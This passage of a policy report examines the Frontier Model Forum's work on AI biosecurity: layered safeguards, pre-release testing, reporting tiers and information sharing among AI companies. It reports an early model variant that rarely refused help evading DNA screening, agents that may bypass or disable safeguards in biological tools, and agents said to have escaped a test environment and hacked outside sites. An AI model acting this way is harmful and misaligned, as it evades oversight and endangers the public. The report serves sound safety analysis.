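Layered safeguards protect more when their failures are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's refusals, a separate filter and DNA screening each miss one harmful attempt in ten. If the failures are independent, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. But if every harmful request that gets past the model also gets past the filter, the filter adds nothing and one attempt in 100 succeeds. Refusals and filters could well fail together, since both rely on language models reading the same text. A DNA manufacturer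 checks the genetic sequence and the customer's identity, so a clever prompt alone would not deceive it.

This is a good argument for screening, but AI could also help an attacker disguise the DNA order. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes asking a new OpenAI model for help in evading screening. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request, and versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. The filters had made up for a failure in the model's own training, as layered safeguards should, but nobody using the finished product would have noticed that one layer was missing. An outside tester discovered this less than three weeks before release, and needed access to an unprotected version to do so.

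The Forum's strongest reason is that capabilities spread. As training gets cheaper, more developers can build a model with a given level of ability, and some of them will add no safeguards, so a company's own protections only delay the danger. In biology the delay may be short, because a relatively lightweight model trained on detailed genetic data can already design new viruses that infect bacteria (Hindustan Times, *Silicon meets DNA*). Outside defences are also slow to build. RAND (2026), announcing a report on defence against AI-enabled biological attacks, warned that some safeguards will take years to develop and test. Governments would therefore have to start before models without safeguards appear.

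This reason also suits the companies, because it shifts attention from their products to other people's. It should not excuse them from protecting the most capable models, since attackers don't yet have an unprotected substitute for those. The Forum doesn't claim otherwise, and calls technical safeguards an important first line of defence.

There is good evidence that current techniques are weak for open-weight models, whose users can get around refusals, monitoring and access control. The remaining option is to limit the model's capabilities, mainly by filtering its training data, which the Forum found in only some members' frameworks. Unlearning is a poor substitute because, according to the Forum, users may be able to reverse it with modest effort.

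The argument is less decisive for models that companies keep on their own servers, because a weak filter is as much a reason to build a better one as to add DNA screening. RAND's recommendations include safeguards for open models, so it has not concluded that technical protection is hopeless for them.

### Who would have to supply them

Whoever develops or deploys the model controls the Forum's 15 technical measures. AI companies can contribute to some of the other six but cannot provide most of them.

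| Defence | Who can provide it | What the Forum suggests AI companies do | Limits that the Forum admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | DNA and RNA manufacturers | Share information on misuse; help build better screening software | Incomplete databases; no legal requirement in July 2025 |
| Customer checks for specialised equipment and sensitive biological databases | Suppliers and database owners | Help develop ways to verify identity | Stolen credentials and shell companies; uneven enforcement between countries |
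| Vetting of laboratory staff | Laboratories | Nothing specific | Cannot reliably predict intent; may miss visitors and hackers |
| Oversight of automated laboratories | Governments, through licences or audits | Nothing specific | Rules lag behind the technology; illicit users may go elsewhere |
| Export controls on pathogens and equipment | National governments | Nothing specific | Depend on international cooperation; expertise is hard to control |
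| Secure networks for sharing threat information | Companies and governments together | Take part | Legal, privacy and commercial obstacles |

Governments have a larger role than the second column suggests, because a manufacturer that screens every order bears a cost that a careless competitor avoids. Only a law can remove that disadvantage, and the Forum's 2026 brief cites an open letter calling for mandatory screening. A buyer could still get around a national law by ordering from abroad, and RAND found that several of the measures it recommends lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

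The Forum deliberately limited its list to measures that prevent a catastrophe and that AI developers could help to strengthen, so the list includes almost nothing about what happens after an attack begins. Three of the nine measures RAND recommends concern early warning, tracing an attack to its source, and rapid response to an outbreak. These three reduce harm whether or not the attacker used AI, and the prospect of being identified may deter a state or a well-funded group that no filter would stop. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* reports similar advice from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which wants the US government to invest in disease surveillance, vaccines and treatments, and forensic work on microbes.

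Some AI companies are helping with these defences individually. OpenAI gives selected developers and governments free use of GPT-Rosalind for work on early warning, diagnostics and vaccines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. OpenAI and Anthropic are also contributing up to £200 million to the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, in kind rather than in cash. According to *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, a British government text reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, OpenAI is offering £100 million in computing power, model credits and access to its models, and Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The lab may find these very useful, but it can't pay for freezers or staff with credits, and the value of the credits depends on prices that the companies set.

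### When AI agents use biological tools

The taxonomy mainly covered chatbots that answer questions. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief covers AI agents that operate biological AI tools, which are specialised models that analyse or design things such as proteins and genomes. The Forum stresses that many of these tools, including those for quality control or harmless classification, are not its main worry.

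It identifies two risks. The first is that agents may lower the barriers to using biological tools. A user normally has to choose the right tool, type commands, prepare the data in the correct format and interpret technical results, which takes training in both biology and computing. An agent that does this work makes existing capabilities available to more people without advancing the science. The Forum cites an assessment by RAND in which agents could already do the first steps, choosing and operating several tools. The NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also observes that coding agents have made computational biology more accessible, while some companies' policies limit how quickly the public gets agents that use biological AI tools.

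The other risk is a higher ceiling of harm, meaning that skilled attackers could do things that were previously impractical. An agent might search far more designs than a team could examine by hand, or combine several tools into one process. The Forum supports this claim less directly than the one about barriers. It describes ways the ceiling could rise, nearly all of them with "may" or "could", and reports no test in which experts with agents produced something more dangerous than they could have without them.

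Testing each part separately can miss both risks. Suppose a company tests its language model on protein design and finds that it does badly. The makers of a design tool test theirs and conclude that only a trained specialist could operate it. Each assessment may be correct, and each party may reasonably release its product. But a beginner who gives the model access to the tool can get designs that neither test predicted, because the model can operate the tool and the tool can do the design work that the model does badly.

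Agents can also weaken the protections on biological tools, some of which have restricted access or were trained without dangerous sequences. The Forum warns that an agent may be able to approximate a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software, or help someone put the missing data back. It also cites RAND experiments suggesting that barriers inside individual tools will probably not be enough, since agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. This weakens the case for making toolmakers responsible only for their tools and AI companies only for their chatbots.

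The Forum therefore wants evaluations to cover models and tools together, and to examine whether an agent can use tools on its own, complete multi-step workflows, reproduce a closed tool from public information, and restore capabilities that a developer deliberately removed. SecureBio's exercise, in which Astra rebuilt biological tools from papers, tested the third of these. OpenAI has since moved further in this direction with two tests described in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). In one, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and plan how to check the results. The other measured whether it could invent new computational methods for biology. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory, and the simulated laboratory leaves out the physical work.

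Monitoring also has to change, because a chatbot filter judges one request and one answer, while an agent's dangerous behaviour may be spread over tool calls, pieces of code and data downloads that all look ordinary. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* gives the example of an agent that retrieves a paper, writes a script, compares a sequence and suggests an experiment. It recommends recording the agent's original objective, changes of plan, requests for further access and any human approvals, so that a supervisor can see the whole sequence in time to stop it. It also acknowledges that such records threaten scientists' privacy and commercial secrets, and that treating ordinary research as suspicious could drive it to places with less oversight.

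The Forum adds that higher-risk work might need additional authorisation and human review, and that developers could open biological tools first to trusted users with defensive aims. These extend measures that the 2025 taxonomy had marked as experimental. The Forum tells its members only that "some" developers "may be well-positioned" to evaluate the combinations and "may also" be well-positioned to add safeguards, which commits no company to doing either.

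A footnote to the brief acknowledges that developers may struggle to find data for training filters that recognise dangerous tool use, because examples of real misuse are rare and realistic invented ones could be information hazards. The Forum also accepts that AI developers can monitor only how their own agents interact with biological tools, not the tools in general. If someone runs an open-weight agent and a downloaded tool on a private computer, no company sees any of the steps, and the first outsider able to notice may be the firm that receives the DNA order.

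## Who is told what the companies find?

AI companies publish summaries of their biological tests, share some warnings with one another privately, and mostly decide for themselves what to tell governments. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum recommended how much of a test to publish, and its members signed an agreement to share information about threats. In May 2026 the Forum advised on how to design rules for reporting AI incidents to public authorities. Outsiders can compare what the companies publish with the Forum's advice, which three members fell short of in 2025, but they can check very little about what the companies share privately.

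### Three audiences for a test result

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts 18 kinds of information about a biological test into three tiers. Under its precautionary principle, information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

| Tier | Who may know | Examples |
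|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Anyone | The research question and general method; who took part; a harmless sample task; the main findings; the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | The full threat model; detailed methods; detailed interpretation of the results; how testers enhanced the model |
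| Private disclosure | The developer, and sometimes the deployer, the evaluator or national security agencies | How to exploit a specific weakness in a specific model; data used to train a model for a biological test; private test questions |

If a company found that its model helped students with one step in growing viruses, the public could learn how many took part and how many succeeded with and without the model. A government agency or a rival developer could also learn what kind of attacker and pathogen the company had in mind. Only the people who need to act on the information would learn which prompts got past the model's refusals.

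The Forum allows a company to share such a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set time, such as 12 months. The time limit makes sense for a model that the company runs itself and will probably have replaced by then, but less so for an open-weight model, because people will still have copies that nobody can repair.

The Forum lists who might belong to a trusted network but doesn't say how anyone gets into one. An independent academic who doubts a company's published result therefore depends on that company's goodwill to see more.

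The Forum recommends sharing the detailed methods of uplift studies only within trusted networks or keeping them entirely private. The wet-lab trial it helped fund was more open. Hong and colleagues published their tasks, measures of success and statistical methods, which they could do safely because participants worked with harmless materials.

### When a worrying result gets less detail

The Forum marked eight of the 18 items with an asterisk, meaning that the right tier may depend on the result. Four of those eight items are normally public: the models tested, sample tasks, the method of analysis and the main findings. Footnotes attach similar conditions to three other public items: the research question, the branch of biology and the description of the participants. The remaining four of the eleven public items have no condition of their own.

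The Forum says companies should normally name the models they test, unless the results would reveal an exploitable weakness that significantly increases biological risk. It also says companies should name models that are already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help fix the problem. These two pieces of advice conflict when a released model has an unfixed weakness of this kind.

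The Forum reports that some experts want companies to be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall risk level. Worrying results could therefore be published in much less detail than reassuring ones.

Details about a model that failed a test are of little use to an attacker, while details about one that passed might be very useful. A mistaken reassurance is also more dangerous than a false alarm, because the company would release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs. Outsiders should therefore be able to examine the evidence behind a reassurance.

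But the public would then learn least about the models of greatest concern. A label such as "High" could describe a model that barely crossed the threshold or one far beyond it, and a government planning its defences would need to know which. Companies also sometimes treat a model as over the threshold because they cannot rule out that it is. Under the Forum's advice, that precaution could lead them to publish less, even when the evidence is ambiguous and outside scrutiny would be valuable.

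Withholding results can also help attackers. If a company published ten detailed scores for one model and only a risk level for its successor, an attacker could guess that the successor was the one worth trying.

Companies could avoid much of this problem by publishing the size of an effect and withholding the method. If a company reported that 30 of 100 novices succeeded with a model and 10 of 100 without it, readers would learn nothing about how to do the task. The Forum says that reporting how human participants performed would probably not increase the risk, so it would have been more consistent for it to recommend publishing such figures whatever the result. OpenAI published detailed scores for GPT-6 Astra while treating the model as "High", so it has been more open than the Forum's advice requires.

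### The dispute over model enhancements

The Forum's experts disagreed about whether companies should publish how they enhanced a model for testing. Testers can often get better results by giving the model software tools, breaking a task into steps or training it further on relevant material. Many experts wanted these methods made public, but the Forum found too little consensus for that and favored sharing them through trusted networks.

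The methods matter because a score depends on how hard the testers tried. Suppose two companies each report that a model got 30% on a virology test. One spent an afternoon trying different prompts, and the other spent three months training the model for the task. The second result is much more reassuring, because an attacker would be less likely to find abilities the company had missed. A reader who sees only the scores cannot tell the two cases apart.

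A full account of what worked in enhancing a model would also show an attacker how to get more out of it, and the techniques can be commercially valuable. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that a company might publish the number of hours it spent on enhancement, or general principles such as the use of tools. The hours would let readers tell an afternoon's work from three months' work, but they are a rough guide, since 20 hours of well-chosen training may achieve more than 200 hours of poor prompting.

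### How an independent standard differs

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published five months after the Forum's brief, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Apart from one independent researcher, they came from GovAI, METR, SecureBio and Stanford University, and they consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies. STREAM is independent of the Forum, although SecureBio has received money from the AI Safety Fund. Its 28 criteria cover what a company reports about a test rather than the test's quality, so a company could meet all of them with a poor test if readers could see that it was poor.

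The standard is partly a response to problems in other industries. McCaslin and colleagues mention the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its medicine Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it. Like drug companies, AI companies publish evidence about their own products, often under pressure to release them quickly.

| Subject | The Forum's brief | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | One, with hazardous details removed | One with a sample answer, and a note on whether it is typical |
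| Threat model | Full version for trusted networks only | Public description of the attacker, the kind of threat and the AI abilities that would help |
| Model enhancements | Details for trusted networks; effort and general principles may be public | Public list of methods, with much more detail for full marks |
| Data used to train the model further for a test | Private | Description needed for full marks |
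| Interpretation of scores | Overall risk level public; detailed interpretation for trusted networks | Public account of which results mattered and which would have changed the conclusion |
| Uncertainty | General limitations, such as low statistical power | Confidence intervals and the number of test runs |
| Internal review | Not covered | How long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed |
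| Withheld details | Go to a narrower audience | Go to an independent party, which makes a public statement about them |
| Kinds of test covered | Benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies | Benchmarks only |

The two documents are closer on secrecy than the table suggests. STREAM cites the Forum's brief on information hazards and doesn't penalise a company for leaving out sensitive details, provided that an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, has seen them and says so in the company's report. Under the Forum's approach, by contrast, a company can decide by itself that a detail is too dangerous to publish, and readers have to trust it.

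Outside review would address much of the problem with worrying results, because a company could keep dangerous details secret and still face some scrutiny. It would work only if the reviewer had enough time, expertise and access. McCaslin and colleagues don't say how to choose the reviewer, so a company could pick a friendly one.

STREAM also shows that a company can publish part of a threat model. One of its example answers describes a small group with no more than undergraduate science degrees and about $15,000, trying to make one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. The description gives a reader enough to judge whether a test is relevant, but it does not name the pathogen or the step at which the group would need help.

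The Forum's brief covers uplift studies and red-team exercises, which can provide stronger evidence than benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary guidance on uplift studies and leave red-teaming for later.

### How three companies' reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It assessed each benchmark separately, rating each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

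No company came close to meeting the whole standard. OpenAI at least partially met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for its test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any one test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. In the overall comparison, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partially met by at least one of the three companies, so each could have improved considerably by copying the others.

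None of them met the remaining seven. They gave no example questions, did not fully explain how they had enhanced their models, and did not state concretely which results would have changed their conclusions.

The most telling omission is the example questions, because the Forum had recommended publishing one for each benchmark. All three companies were members, and they released their reports between four weeks and just over three months after the brief. The reports may have been well under way by then, and the Forum had described its advice as general rather than absolute. But publishing one question with the sensitive parts removed was one of its easiest requests to meet, and OpenAI had already done so in a 2024 study.

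Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may fear giving away dangerous information or letting test questions leak into the data used to train later models. Publishing a single redacted question would pose little risk of either, but without one, readers may have almost no way to tell what a test measures. For example, Anthropic reported results from a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without enough detail to show whether the questions tested factual recall or the ability to plan.

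The omissions also affected how readers would understand the results. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio used the harder version, which asks for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which format it used but did not tell readers that the format might be hiding an improvement. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

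Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison favors the model on the virology test, because it took an easier version than the experts did. Even so, readers would have wanted to know the broad conclusion.

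All three scorers had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements, though they let the companies comment before finalising the scores. They also chose companies that were already relatively open, so the industry as a whole would probably have scored lower. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra fits that impression, since it states how many protocols one test used, who wrote them and how many experts took the test.

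### What the companies agreed to tell one another

The six members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after a year of work by their experts and lawyers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had already arranged some early briefings, notifying researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. The agreement covers three categories:

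- vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak or a way of corrupting a model's training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help develop a biological weapon

Two of these clearly matter for biology. A jailbreak that makes one company's model answer questions about pathogens may work on another's, so a warning could protect both. If one company's tests revealed an unexpected ability, the others could look for it in their own models.

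It is less clear whether a company could warn the others about a dangerous person, because the definition of threats covers attacks on the model, not on the public. In 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists over work that could support biological weapons, and some of them may only have asked questions, without attacking the model. The Forum's examples include "potential threat actors", so a broad reading of the definition might cover such users. Under a strict reading, someone banned by one company could open an account with another, and the second company would not know about the ban.

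The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses for shared information, including improving safeguards, designing tests, detecting misuse, planning for incidents and doing safety research. For example, a company that receives a collection of jailbreaks may use it to create artificial examples and train its own model to resist them. Every permitted use must serve safety or security, a rule meant to stop a company from using a rival's disclosures to build a better product.

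Competitors also need legal protection before they can talk, because exchanging commercially sensitive information can break competition law. A discussion of one model's dangerous abilities might lead to an informal agreement about when each company will release its next one. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure the companies comply with antitrust law.

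The text of the agreement is not on the Forum's list of publications. Since the agreement is voluntary, it presumably lets members share information without requiring them to. The Forum's public descriptions do not mention how quickly a company should warn the others or what happens if one misuses what it receives. Companies have mixed incentives to share, since a company that reports a weakness helps its rivals and admits a flaw in its own product. The Forum observes that sharing soon loses its value if participants fear competitive disadvantage or legal liability.

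Only the six members take part. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum still described the arrangement as a pilot that it hoped to extend to other frontier AI companies.

### What the members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, is the fullest account of the first year. It reports that members exchanged information on security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In May 2026 the Forum added that this had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it has not given an example or said how many warnings members exchanged.

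The agreement's most relevant result for biology is a set of resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that a vaccine researcher and an attacker might both send. The Forum developed guidance on how models should respond to these prompts, along with sets of test questions, for both biology and cybersecurity. Shared guidance could be very useful because companies' models refuse different prompts, so a user refused by one can try another.

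In February the Forum said it would tell the public more about these resources later in the year. By September, none of the titles on its list of publications was about them. The Forum may have shared the ones on biology privately, since it also said that some of its resources were too sensitive to publish.

The best outside evidence that companies use the channel concerns commercial rivalry. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the answers their models give. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

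Distillation is partly a safety problem, because a copy may lack the safeguards that stop the original from helping someone make a pathogen. It also costs Silicon Valley's AI developers billions of dollars in profit each year, according to a person the newspaper cited who was familiar with American officials' estimates. The use of the channel that outsiders can confirm therefore also protects its members' revenue. This doesn't mean that the companies neglect biology, where they have better reasons to keep quiet.

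The Future of Life Institute concluded in November 2025 that it was unclear how the agreement was being implemented and used. The Forum's later updates describe the permitted uses and the broad types of information exchanged, but outsiders still have only the Forum's word that the exchanges improved safety.

The Forum could give better evidence by publishing, each year, the number of warnings in each category, the typical delay between a discovery and a warning, and the share of warnings that led a recipient to change something. A figure such as "40 biological jailbreaks, 31 of which also worked on another member's model" would show whether the channel was useful without giving an attacker a method to copy.

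### What governments hear

The Forum's mandate includes sharing information with governments, but in June 2026 the only agreement listed on its *FMF Information Sharing* page was the one among the six companies. The Forum has said it will explore sharing with governments.

For now, governments learn about models mainly through separate arrangements with individual companies. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* describes agreements that let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test those companies' models before and after release. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary system for giving the government early access to some frontier models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order also called for classified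 tests, but of cyber rather than biological abilities.

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that four AI companies had made only limited commitments to notify governments. Anthropic had promised to tell a US government body if a model needed more than the company's standard level of protection, though it has since rewritten that policy. Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform authorities if a model posed a serious risk that the company had not mitigated. The Institute found no such commitment from OpenAI or Meta, and found that none of the four had published a framework for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI told the Institute that it had internal plans for responding to incidents and could quickly withdraw a model worldwide.

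Axios reports that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, told lawmakers that companies would need quick and sensitive ways to alert the government to new AI threats, and ways to share information with one another.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

In the May 2026 brief, the Forum argues that people often confuse three different activities, and that rules designed for one can damage another.

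| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Exchanging knowledge about safety | Formally notifying a public authority | Containing an incident and recovering from it |
| When | Continuously | After an event that meets set criteria | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Who takes part | Companies, researchers, governments | Usually a company informing an authority | Mainly the company's own teams, with outside help if needed |
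| Usual basis | Voluntary | Usually a legal duty | The company's own plans |

If a company discovers that a user has jailbroken its model and obtained detailed help with a toxin, blocking the account and fixing the weakness is incident response. Telling the other five members about the jailbreak is information sharing, and notifying an agency about the user, when the law requires it, is incident reporting. The other companies need to know how the jailbreak works but not who used it, while the police might need to know only who used it.

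The Forum limits its own role to information sharing. Two days after the brief came out, it gave a presentation with the same title at a US government workshop and said it was not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

Its brief nevertheless offers much advice to people who write such rules. The Forum warns that a broad definition of an incident would produce so many reports that officials might miss the serious ones, and that a vague one would lead companies to report different things. It adds that short deadlines can force companies to explain an event before they understand it, and that a duty to report does not give an agency the staff to act on what it receives. It also opposes rules under which sharing information with other companies would create a duty to report, because companies would then share less.

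### Should companies have to report near misses?

These warnings matter most for near misses and early warning signs, which the Forum thinks are generally better shared voluntarily than through formal reports.

Its concern about volume is reasonable, especially in biology, where harmless and dangerous questions look alike. Suppose a company's filter examines a million conversations about biology in a month, 20 of them from people who intend harm. If the filter catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise about 10,000 alarms, of which 18 are real. A duty to report every alarm would give an agency more than 500 false reports for each true one. False positives led Anthropic to loosen its biology filters in 2026, which suggests that the problem also occurs in practice.

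The worry about discouraging openness is also plausible. A company's lawyers might well advise against telling a competitor about a jailbreak if doing so could start a legal deadline or lead to a fine. It is also often hard to tell why someone asked a biological question, and a hasty report could put an innocent scientist under investigation.

Better rules could deal with most of these problems, however. A law could require companies to report only cases that a human investigator had confirmed as serious, which in the example would be no more than 18 a month. It could also protect companies from penalties based on information they shared in good faith, and the Forum wants clearer legal protections for sharing. The law could also set separate deadlines for the first notice and the full explanation. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the EU's code of practice already does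 this by requiring a first report within 2 to 15 days and a final one within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

Reporting near misses is also especially important in biology. The Forum wants reportable incidents defined by concrete thresholds or categories of harm. But a successful biological attack using AI would be extremely rare, so a definition based on actual harm might produce no reports until the first disaster. Almost everything a government could learn before then would come from failed attempts, suspicious users, or safeguards that stopped someone only by luck.

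Voluntary sharing could supply that information if governments took part, but the Forum's current arrangement includes neither governments nor companies outside the Forum. For example, the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared information about incidents with other companies. A legal duty could cover every developer that operates in a country, including those with the weakest safeguards.

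Others have called for wider reporting since the brief came out. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested in October 2026 that interested countries pilot a shared system. He said near misses may not trigger existing reporting duties but can still teach useful lessons, citing aviation as an example. The Forum also mentions aviation as a model, so the two sides disagree more about who should hear of near misses than about whether they matter.

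Wong spoke after incidents at several Forum members. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. Soon afterwards Anthropic, Meta and Google said that their AI had also hacked other organisations. The agreement's capabilities of concern include cyberattacks and models acting on their own, so members were free to warn one another about early signs, but outsiders can't tell whether any did.

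A larger group of technology companies has proposed a different voluntary channel. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, more than 120 organisations published plans in August 2026 for a confidential exchange that would cover near misses as well as incidents. No single company could control its findings, and it could publish tests and guidance for everyone to use. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told the magazine that near misses would be the most valuable part, because an AI agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. The plan was still a draft, and companies with something embarrassing to report could stay out.

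## What have the companies jointly asked of governments?

Through the Frontier Model Forum, the six companies have asked the US government for research, technical standards, voluntary tests of their models and clearer law on sharing information. The Forum has not asked for binding duties on AI developers in its submissions that touch on biology. The clearest joint call for a new law came in June 2026, when executives from five of the six companies signed an open letter with scientists, former officials and DNA manufacturers. They asked Congress to make DNA synthesis screening mandatory, which would put legal duties on DNA manufacturers but not on AI developers.

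### Who is asking

The Forum's consensus documents, letters signed by executives and the companies' own lobbying are easy to confuse because they involve the same companies. The Forum's documents are the most cautious. The Forum says its comments to government reflect areas of consensus, so a request that one member strongly opposed would probably not appear in them. An open letter represents only the people who sign it, and a company acting alone can ask for whatever it likes. When the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan in early 2025, the Forum replied for all six members, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sent separate responses, according to Just Security.

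The Forum has a policy against lobbying. Its director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in 2026 that he would not advocate specific measures because policymakers and the public need trusted channels for information about AI. Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, testimony to a congressional committee and replies to an agency's published request for comments do not count as lobbying contacts, so the Forum can do both and keep to its policy. All three of its written submissions discussed here answered questions in a government invitation, but the Forum chose what to recommend.

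### What the Forum told US agencies

In September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum (2024) commented on draft guidance from the US standards agency, NIST, and its AI Safety Institute on how developers should prevent the misuse of powerful models. The Forum asked the agency to state explicitly that developers should measure "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other resources. The Forum accepted that absolute risk may be the better measure for a problem such as bias, where it matters whether a system is biased at all.

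In biology, marginal risk means the same as uplift. NIST's draft counted other AI models among the alternative resources, so the baseline changes as those models change. The Forum did not ask NIST to fix a date for the comparison or to require a figure for total risk as well.

The Forum also asked NIST to clarify which outside experts developers should consult. For threats involving synthetic biology, the Forum recommended microbiologists, virologists and others with doctorates and laboratory experience. This was good advice, since people without that experience could easily think an answer was usable because it was fluent.

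The Forum's other main request was that developers be allowed to disclose less about their tests. NIST wanted developers to document their tests in enough detail for others to reproduce them. The Forum replied that too much detail could help attackers and let test questions leak into training data, and suggested publishing some prompts and withholding the rest. It did not suggest that a government body or independent reviewer should see the withheld prompts.

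The second submission, *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (3 December 2024), was more specific to biology. In it, the Frontier Model Forum answered the AI Safety Institute's questions about specialised chemical and biological models. The Forum asked for research on how general-purpose models interact with these tools, including whether a language model could help someone use a tool, operate one by itself, or extract a restricted one. It also asked for tests of what models know about where dangerous pathogens are stored, how laboratories protect them, and how people get around restrictions on controlled substances. It suggested that the world's AI safety institutes help set norms for reporting the results.

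These questions were useful in 2024, when, as the Forum noted, hardly anyone had studied the interactions. But almost all the requests were for more research. The officials had also asked about existing defences against biological threats, and the Forum's answer did not mention DNA synthesis screening. Nearly 20 months later, the Forum still listed better tests of agents combined with biological tools as future work.

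The third submission, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025), went to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) on 14 March 2025, for the AI Action Plan. It contained requests in three areas:

- investment in the science of measuring AI systems and managing their risks, with NIST and the national laboratories in a leading role
- American leadership in setting international standards, and closer work with foreign bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute
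- government testing of models for national security risks, including voluntary tests before and after release and new test facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories

The last area is the most important for biology. The Forum argued that government has expertise and intelligence on CBRN threats that nobody else has. A company can test what information its model can provide about a pathogen, but it is unlikely to know which groups are trying to obtain that pathogen. Government testers could use such intelligence to choose more realistic tests. But the Forum wanted the programme to be voluntary, so a developer with a worrying model could decline to take part.

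The Forum adapted its language to the new administration. In 2024 it described its purpose as advancing the "safe" development of frontier AI. In March 2025 it wrote "secure" instead and cited an executive order from President Trump's first term. Its requests changed less than its wording, since it asked for better measurement in both years.

The Forum's submission again left out DNA synthesis screening, while federal policy on it was in doubt. Two months earlier, Trump had rescinded the executive order that led to the government's 2024 screening framework. The Forum did not ask him to keep or replace the framework, although that July it listed screening among its safeguards and noted that no law required it. The omission may reflect the Forum's focus on AI models, but the submission was an easy opportunity to support a defence that did not depend on the Forum's members.

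In both 2024 and 2025, the Forum gave the immaturity of the science as a reason for its requests. Without agreed tests, it is hard to write a law that bans models above a certain level of danger. But the lack of tests is a weaker reason not to require simpler things, such as telling an agency when a company believes its own model has crossed a threshold. The Forum neither proposed nor opposed such a requirement in its submissions.

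### The director's testimony

On 4 June 2026 Meserole testified to the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. The hearing was about hacking, and he mentioned biological threats only in a footnote, where he explained that the Forum's information-sharing agreement also covers CBRN risks.

Besides advising governments to build on existing channels, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies can share without breaking antitrust or export control law. He also wanted to know when information companies volunteer to an agency might become public. Both requests address real obstacles to sharing warnings, whether about a biological jailbreak or a software flaw. Granting them would reduce the companies' legal risk, but he did not ask for a duty to share anything in return.

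Meserole said that models' hacking abilities had followed a trend visible for nearly two years, and that policymakers should not have been surprised. He also said that many developers already had voluntary channels with the government, and concluded that officials should strengthen them. But if the companies could see the trend and officials were still caught off guard, the channels had not worked well, which could also be a reason to make some reporting compulsory.

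### The open letter of June 2026

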